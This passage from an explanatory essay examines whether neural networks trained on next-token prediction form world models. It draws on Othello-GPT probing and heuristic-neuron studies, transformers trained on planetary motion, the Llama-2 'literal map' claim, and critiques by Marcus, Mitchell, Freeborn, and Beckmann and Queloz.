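| LSTM, trained on the sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, the trained transformer's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer often gave different answers for the same position. All the networks' scores fell as the number of positions in the row increased. For Othello, learning to predict moves didn't help the transformer respect the board in new tasks, and made it worse at telling boards apart.

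Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. After Black opens with C5, for example, White can play C4, C6 or E6, and White would have the same three moves if the disc on C5 were missing. Knowing about the disc doesn't help at that point if a network only has to predict the next move.

Two results suggest that the networks group together boards with the same legal moves. When researchers trained networks to output the full board, the wrong boards often had the same legal moves as the right ones. In the main experiment, networks also gave more similar answers for different boards when the legal moves were the same.

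A network can score poorly even when its activations encode the board. They also carry other information, such as the move number and traces of the order of moves. Further training can draw on any of this, and the network then gives different answers for two move sequences that lead to the same board. A poor score shows that the network doesn't favour the board over this other information when it learns something new. That matters to anyone who wants to reuse the network, but a linear probe could still read all 64 squares from the activations, and editing the squares there could still change the next move.

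The taxi network groups intersections while also keeping a detailed map. Beckmann and colleagues found that for 91% of intersections, the signal most resembled the average for intersections with the same legal moves. Yet the individual intersections could still be told apart almost perfectly. They argue that the grouping helps, because if the network confuses two intersections that allow the same moves, its next move is still legal. In a smaller network whose training they followed, the groups formed first and the individual intersections separated later.

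### Planets and the wrong force

The most striking result in the 2025 paper comes from physics. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

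where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The predicted forces were poor. To find out what law these predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three didn't include the distance. When the researchers trained a comparison model on the true masses, positions and velocities, the same method recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer relies on separate rules of thumb that work for particular parts of the data.

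The comparison model had an advantage. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a network that receives only positions can learn little about it. This could explain much of the error in the size of the forces. It is less likely to explain why the formulas leave out distance, since the positions show how far each planet is from its star.

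### How Othello-GPT works out its board

Rules of thumb have also turned up inside Othello-GPT. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues examined individual neurons in 2024 and found many that follow simple local rules. They called their post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. One neuron in the second layer implements this rule:

*If a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player.*

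A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares run from it straight towards the centre. The rule is often right, because the new disc has trapped discs along that line. But the rule doesn't check any colours. Suppose the player already had a disc on B4, the opponent holds C4 and D4, and A4 was legal because it trapped discs along another line. The discs on C4 and D4 don't flip, so the rule marks both squares wrongly unless other neurons correct it.

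*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search for such rules. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron is from up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the contents of squares, the latest move and the latest flips. In the sixth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of 2,048 neurons (45%) with an R² above 0.7. A typical rule in the later layers detects an empty square, an opponent's disc and one of the player's own discs next to each other in that order on a diagonal, which makes the empty square a legal move.

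The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. A move's probability fell by 0.057 on average in positions where that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 where a different pattern did. For squares outside the central area, the probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases of the first kind and 0.8% of the second. The rules therefore describe part of what the network does, but switching off the neurons rarely removed nearly all of a move's probability, so other parts of the network must contribute too. Slightly more than half of the neurons in that layer don't fit a short rule by this standard.

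### Does a bag of rules count as a world model?

The bag of heuristics is weaker evidence than Vafa and colleagues suggest when they cite it to support their view that Othello networks rely on shortcuts instead of the board. The neurons that detect legal moves take the contents of squares as input, so they work on an internal board. The network uses local rules to build that board and to read moves from it.

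The rules of Othello can be written as a list of local patterns. Each consists of an empty square, a run of opposing discs and one of the player's own discs at the end. Counting every playable square, direction and length of run gives 960 patterns, and a move is legal exactly when at least one matches. A network with 2,048 neurons in each layer has enough neurons for a separate detector for each pattern. If all 960 detectors were right, the network's predictions would follow the rules perfectly, but it would still look like a bag of rules to anyone who studied one neuron at a time.

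Coherence depends on whether the rules are complete and agree with each other. The network trained on synthetic games does very well by this standard. Different orders of moves lead it to the same predictions, and editing its board gave the right moves even when no legal game could have produced that board. The championship network's rules are incomplete. It plays legally until someone makes an unusual move, and soon goes wrong after that.

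A list of patterns doesn't extend to new cases the way a general rule does. A person who knows the principle of trapping discs can apply it on a 10x10 board, but a detector for A4 and B4 doesn't help with the new squares. The poor results on new tasks also suggest that what Othello-GPT learned doesn't generalize well. Its board is coherent within the game it was trained on, but there is little sign so far that it serves any other purpose.

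### When a move breaks the rules

Cao and colleagues looked for traces of rule-breaking in the sequence of activations as a whole. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the list of activations after move $t$. They compared each step with the usual length at that point in a legal game, and then compared the four steps from a given move onward with the four before it. After an illegal move the steps tended to become shorter.

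This is a weak detector of illegal moves, but it is better than chance. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, and a more elaborate version reaches about 75%. It works better for moves that trap nothing (76%) than for moves onto occupied squares (60%). Unlike the linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves, it needs no labelled examples, so it suggests that illegal moves disturb the network's normal processing. Cao and colleagues have not tested whether the shorter steps affect the network's predictions.

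### Two sets of rules in one network

A network may also have to deal with more than one consistent world. In one of the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues used for training, the two games had identical rules but different names for the squares. The board that the network learned didn't depend on those names. Matching probe directions for the two games had an average similarity of only 0.03, but one rotation, which turns all the directions together and keeps the angles between them, raised it to 0.98. The same procedure gives 0.68 for random directions.

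The case is harder when the two games' rules conflict, as with the variant that flips only the outermost two trapped discs. Chawla and colleagues found a part of the fourth layer that responds only to squares where the two games' boards differ. The fifth layer passes this signal on, and the signal determines which game's rules shape the prediction.

They tested this by adjusting the signal on openings that are legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one game, 48% normally went to standard Othello moves. Pushing the signal one way raised that share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%. So the network uses a shared board for both games and adds a small mechanism for where they differ.

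The network behaved differently on the variant that removes trapped discs. In that game, a player may move next to any of their own discs. Of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19,500 are still legal in standard Othello after five moves, and about 19 after ten. When Chawla and colleagues gave the network longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67%.

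On ordinary games of the variant, the same probe worked well. The network had learned the variant's board but largely stopped computing it when the moves looked like standard Othello. Adding a signal for the variant in the second layer brought the accuracy back up to 77%. This shortcut usually does no harm, because such a sequence almost certainly comes from standard Othello. As with the long taxi rides, the network's picture of the world is least reliable in situations that almost never appeared in its training data.

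## What did the pictures change in the argument over world models?

Researchers ran most of these tests after the argument became public in 2023. The public argument began with a story about a crow, and a map of the world followed about nine months later.

### The crow and the "literal map"

Kenneth Li told the crow parable in The Gradient in January 2023 and credited it to Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both main Othello papers. In the full story, the crow also nudges a seed into place after each move and looks over the seeds before it calls its own move. Li concludes that the crow has a representation of the game that people can interpret and control. He adds that the crow may have no idea what makes a good move or what it means to play, and he makes no claim about whether it understands anything.

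The crow story makes the board look easier to find than it was. In the story, the crow lays out the grid on the windowsill, where anyone can see it. Li and colleagues needed probes to find a board in the model, and they arranged the squares themselves. The story's prank with the seeds is closer to the real experiment.

Li's summary is broader than his experiment. He writes that "these language models" develop world models and rely on them to generate sequences, but he tested only one small network design on one game. Near the end, he acknowledges that researchers know at best a small fraction of the world model in a real large language model.

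On 4 October 2023, Wes Gurnee announced on X that he and Max Tegmark had found "a literal map of the world" inside Llama-2. Tegmark went further, writing that language models are not "mere stochastic parrots" and that Llama-2 contains a detailed model of the world, "quite literally". Soon afterwards, Marcus wrote that the paper had 1.6 million views on X and that the count was still rising.

The map shows only that locations can be decoded from Llama-2's inner states. To refute the view that language models merely parrot text, Tegmark needed evidence that Llama-2 uses this location information, and the paper's evidence for that came from editing a handful of neurons.

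### How the abstract changed

In the first version of their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark contrasted superficial statistics with a coherent model of the process behind the data, which they called a world model. They concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models", a line Marcus quoted in his reply.

In the abstract for the 2024 ICLR conference, Gurnee and Tegmark instead contrast superficial statistics with representations "that reflect the real world". In their conclusion, they replace "literal world models" with "basic ingredients of a world model" and mention the need for further investigation. The sentences that report the findings are the same in both versions, so they changed the interpretation.

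The strongest of the three claims is that a language model has learned a coherent model of the process behind the data. Saying that its representations reflect the world requires little more than being able to decode information about the world from them. The new wording is therefore closer to what the probes had shown, though the abstract also calls the representations "grounded", which is a large part of what the sceptics dispute.

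Elsewhere in the reworded paper, Gurnee and Tegmark state that their maps and timelines aren't a dynamic causal world model in their own right. But they write in the discussion that next-token prediction alone is enough to learn "a literal map of the world", given a large enough model and enough data. They don't explain the change to the abstract, so it is unclear whether critics, reviewers or second thoughts prompted it.

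### Marcus: can anyone question the map?

Marcus had little doubt about the results, but he objected to the word "model". In his view, a model is something a system can use for new purposes, such as navigation, robotics or answering a question nobody has asked before, and "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". He borrowed a joke from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati that Google Search has a model of physics because the number of search results correlates with physical facts.

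Marcus also guessed that if someone paused a chess game with ChatGPT after 37 moves, ChatGPT couldn't reliably give the number of white bishops left. He allowed that the system might represent some state of the game, but he doubted that it could use that state flexibly. His examples concern the chatbots of 2023 and are no guide to current ones, but the distinction between representing a state and using it flexibly still matters. A probe can recover the number of bishops almost perfectly from the inner states of Karvonen's chess networks, but the networks only output moves, so they can't answer a question about how many bishops are left.

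Ernest Davis proposed testing the world map with a city that the probe wrongly places in the Atlantic. The tester asks the model how far that city is from one that the probe places correctly. For example, Boston, Massachusetts, is about 5,300 km from London, but the probe might place it halfway to Boston, England, about 2,600 km from London. If the model answers 2,600 km, it is probably using the decoded position, including the error. Davis bet heavily against this result.

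But the model could answer 5,300 km and still have a map. It may have memorised the distance, or it may encode Boston's location more accurately than the probe extracted it. The test can therefore count against the probe's map more easily than against the idea that the model has a map at all.

In preliminary experiments, Gurnee and Tegmark found that their models had trouble with basic questions about how places and dates relate to each other, unless the models reasoned in several steps. They mention this as an obstacle to running interventions. It also lends some support to Marcus and Davis, because a model that could use a map directly should answer such questions easily.

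### Mitchell: a clockwork model or a bag of rules?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she recalls that the 2022 Othello board did not impress her, because the nonlinear probes might have computed the board themselves. Others were impressed, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team. Mitchell reconsidered after Nanda and colleagues used linear probes. She and some collaborators tried to disprove that result and failed.

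Mitchell now accepts that Othello-GPT uses its board, but she still questions what kind of model the board is. She thinks a world model should be causal, relevant to the task, abstract or compressed, and easy to use. Her standard example is an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system that anyone can use to see where the planets will be. She contrasts it with the system of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, in which planets move on small circles that move on larger circles. His system predicted the sky quite well but was complicated and hard to apply to new questions.

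She thinks that the local rules inside Othello-GPT make it more like Ptolemy's system, if the findings about those rules hold up. She guesses that people form compact models because they have limited memory, speed and energy. A large network can store an enormous number of special rules, so it has less need to find a general one. She suggests that machines may need constraints too before they think more abstractly.

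An experiment on arithmetic fits that suggestion. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a small network that other researchers had trained to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it became nearly perfect on new sums, because it had learned to treat numbers as angles and add the angles. This happened only when the training penalised large weights. So networks can find compact rules, at least for simple arithmetic, and pressure towards simplicity helps.

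### Two philosophical accounts that include Othello-GPT

Beckmann and Queloz, who also worked on the reply about the taxi networks, distinguish three kinds of understanding in their preprint. A network has conceptual understanding if it connects many descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it represents facts, and a stronger form of it if it also updates those representations as the facts change. Their main example of this is Othello-GPT, because it updates its representation of the board after every move. A network has principled understanding if it finds a compact rule that unifies the facts, as the arithmetic network did.

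One objection that researchers have taken seriously compares Othello-GPT to a climate model. A climate model produces jet streams even if none of its variables represents one, and a good classifier could find them in the simulation. Nobody would say that the climate model therefore understands jet streams, so according to the objection, finding the board inside Othello-GPT is no reason to say that it understands the board.

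They reply that linear probes can read the board, so the network stores it in a simple form. They add that the probe directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other, so the layout resembles a real board, and that editing this stored board changes the moves the network predicts.

The edits are the strongest reply to doubts about world models, and the layout of the squares is the weakest. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network uses the layout. They point out that an ordinary Othello program might store neighbouring squares at unrelated addresses in memory. Such a program would still track the board perfectly, so a scrambled layout wouldn't have counted against Othello-GPT.

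David Freeborn sets a deliberately weak standard for understanding in the preprint *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026). A system has "systematic understanding" of a property if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable conventions connect that model to its subject, and the model supports reliable predictions. In Othello, the conventions include the rule that each token names one square. Freeborn separates evidence that the board can be decoded from evidence that the network uses it, finds both, and concludes that Othello-GPT meets this standard.

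Freeborn doesn't claim to capture what people ordinarily mean by understanding. He also thinks that neural networks' understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that it consists of many fragments that are each reliable in their own area but don't combine into a few general principles. He considers Othello-GPT a mild case, because its board makes sense only when researchers label the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

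### Disagreements about evidence and about words

| Who | What they ask for | Main case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | A representation that people can read and change, and that the network relies on | Othello-GPT | It has one |
| Marcus | A model that gives reliable answers to new questions | Llama-2's map | It isn't one |
| Mitchell | A causal, compact model that is easy to use | Othello-GPT | Causal, but probably not compact |
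| Beckmann and Queloz | A record of facts that the network updates and uses | Othello-GPT | It has one |
| Freeborn | An internal model that tracks real regularities and predicts reliably | Othello-GPT | It has one |

The two camps are often discussing different cases, since the favourable verdicts are about Othello and the flat rejection is about the map. Someone could agree with Li about Othello-GPT and with Marcus about Llama-2 without contradiction.

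Nobody in the table denies that the state can be decoded. Whether a network uses it is a question of evidence. In the Othello case, Mitchell was sceptical at first, but better experiments persuaded her that the network's internal board affects its moves. Editing Llama-2's map and then asking the model about distances could provide similar evidence in the argument between Davis and Tegmark.

Measurement can settle only part of the disagreement over coherence. Researchers can measure how often a network breaks the rules after an unusual move, but how many failures a world model may have depends on how the term is defined.

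Mitchell and Freeborn are the clearest example of a disagreement that no experiment on the network would resolve. Both describe networks as patchworks of local rules. She doubts that the result is an abstract world model, while he calls it understanding, though fractured. Suppose that Othello-GPT contained exactly the 960 local patterns that determine every legal move. Freeborn counts a pattern as real if it describes the data more briefly than a full list and predicts better than chance. The 960 patterns easily meet this standard because they are far shorter than a list of 20 million games. By Mitchell's standard they seem long, because a person can state the rule in one sentence.

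Marcus concedes that much depends on what people mean by "model", a point he credits to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. But he also predicts that systems without the right kind of model will be unreliable. Researchers can test that prediction, so his dispute with Tegmark is about more than definitions.

### From one game to a language model

Some researchers had argued that no system trained to guess the next word could learn more than a list of correlations. Othello-GPT was a response to that claim, which a single counterexample is enough to refute. It shows that a network trained on next-token prediction can build and use a representation of a hidden state.

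A counterexample can't show that the same thing usually happens. Nanda made this distinction in an online discussion of his results, where he called Othello-GPT clear evidence that a world model is possible but treated whether one forms in practice as a separate question. He also noted that the network only has to predict the next move, so it can devote a lot of capacity to representing the board. A language model has to divide its capacity among grammar, facts, style and much else.

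Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is simple. They warn against extrapolating too far, since the game is a closed system with 64 squares, three possible states per square and no hidden information, while the wider world is open-ended and noisy. The board still allows up to about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, far too many to memorise, but each has an exact description that a researcher can check.

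The training data also made tracking the board unusually useful. As Li points out, the board contains everything in the list of moves that helps predict the next one, so a network that tracks the board can make the best possible prediction in random legal games. No comparable state determines the next word of a novel or a news report.

Freeborn adds that language puts an extra step between the tokens and the world. A list of Othello moves determines the position on the board, but a sentence may be false, ambiguous or fictional. He therefore separates the question of whether a language model understands language from the question of whether that gives it an understanding of the world, and leaves both for later work.

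General language models contain features that influence what they write. Beckmann and Queloz cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Researchers found a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images. When they set it to ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. This shows that changing a model's inner states can change what it writes far outside a board game. But the experiment involved only one concept, and no rule specifies the right answer when that feature is amplified, as the rules of Othello specify the legal moves for an edited board.

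Gurnee and Tegmark studied a general language model directly, so their result doesn't depend on whether findings from a model trained on a game carry over to language models. The Othello result is convincing because interventions thoroughly tested whether the model uses its board representation, and Gurnee and Tegmark's work lacks an equally thorough test for the map. Neither experiment fills the gap in the other, because the two were done on different models.

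### What a picture adds to a score

An accuracy figure would have supported most of the same claims as the pictures. Some of the points in this section about what the pictures added come from the researchers and critics, and others are inferences from how people used the pictures. No experiment has compared readers who saw a picture with readers who saw only a score.

Pictures make some errors easy to find. An R² of 0.911 does not show that some North American cities were placed in the Atlantic. According to Marcus, within a couple of hours of being asked about the paper, Davis had spotted these errors in its main figure. It is safe to infer that the figure made this possible. Gurnee and Tegmark report a similar benefit. The average error for left-out countries showed only that the predictions had become worse, and they needed a plot to see that the direction was usually still right.

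A map can also reveal a weakness that R² doesn't show. Barenholtz's country-average predictor scored higher than Llama-2, but its map would have only one dot per country, so the lack of detail within countries would be obvious. This is again an inference, since Barenholtz compared scores rather than maps.

Some pictures led researchers to questions that a score could not, such as how the squares relate to each other inside the network. When Li and colleagues plotted the probes' weights, they saw a shape that Li compares to a cloth draped over a ball. Beckmann and Queloz redrew the plot with linear probes and found clearer rows and columns, and Lee and colleagues later measured how much of the layout comes from the network. Li also suggests that someone who had never played Othello could perhaps work out its rule from the saliency maps, but he describes no test of this.

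The pictures probably helped to persuade people too, but there is little evidence for that. Gurnee's announcement combined an image with the words "literal map", and we can't separate their effects by counting views. The image makes the word "literal" easy to accept, because readers see a finished map but not the thousands of coordinates that the researchers used to train the probe.

Specialists can also read too much into a picture. Beckmann and Queloz take the many bright squares on the championship network's saliency map as a sign that the network attends to the whole position, as an expert would. But poor edits may account for some of those squares. The same network also failed the coherence tests of Vafa and colleagues, and its board is less reliable than that of the other network, whose map looks less like expert understanding.
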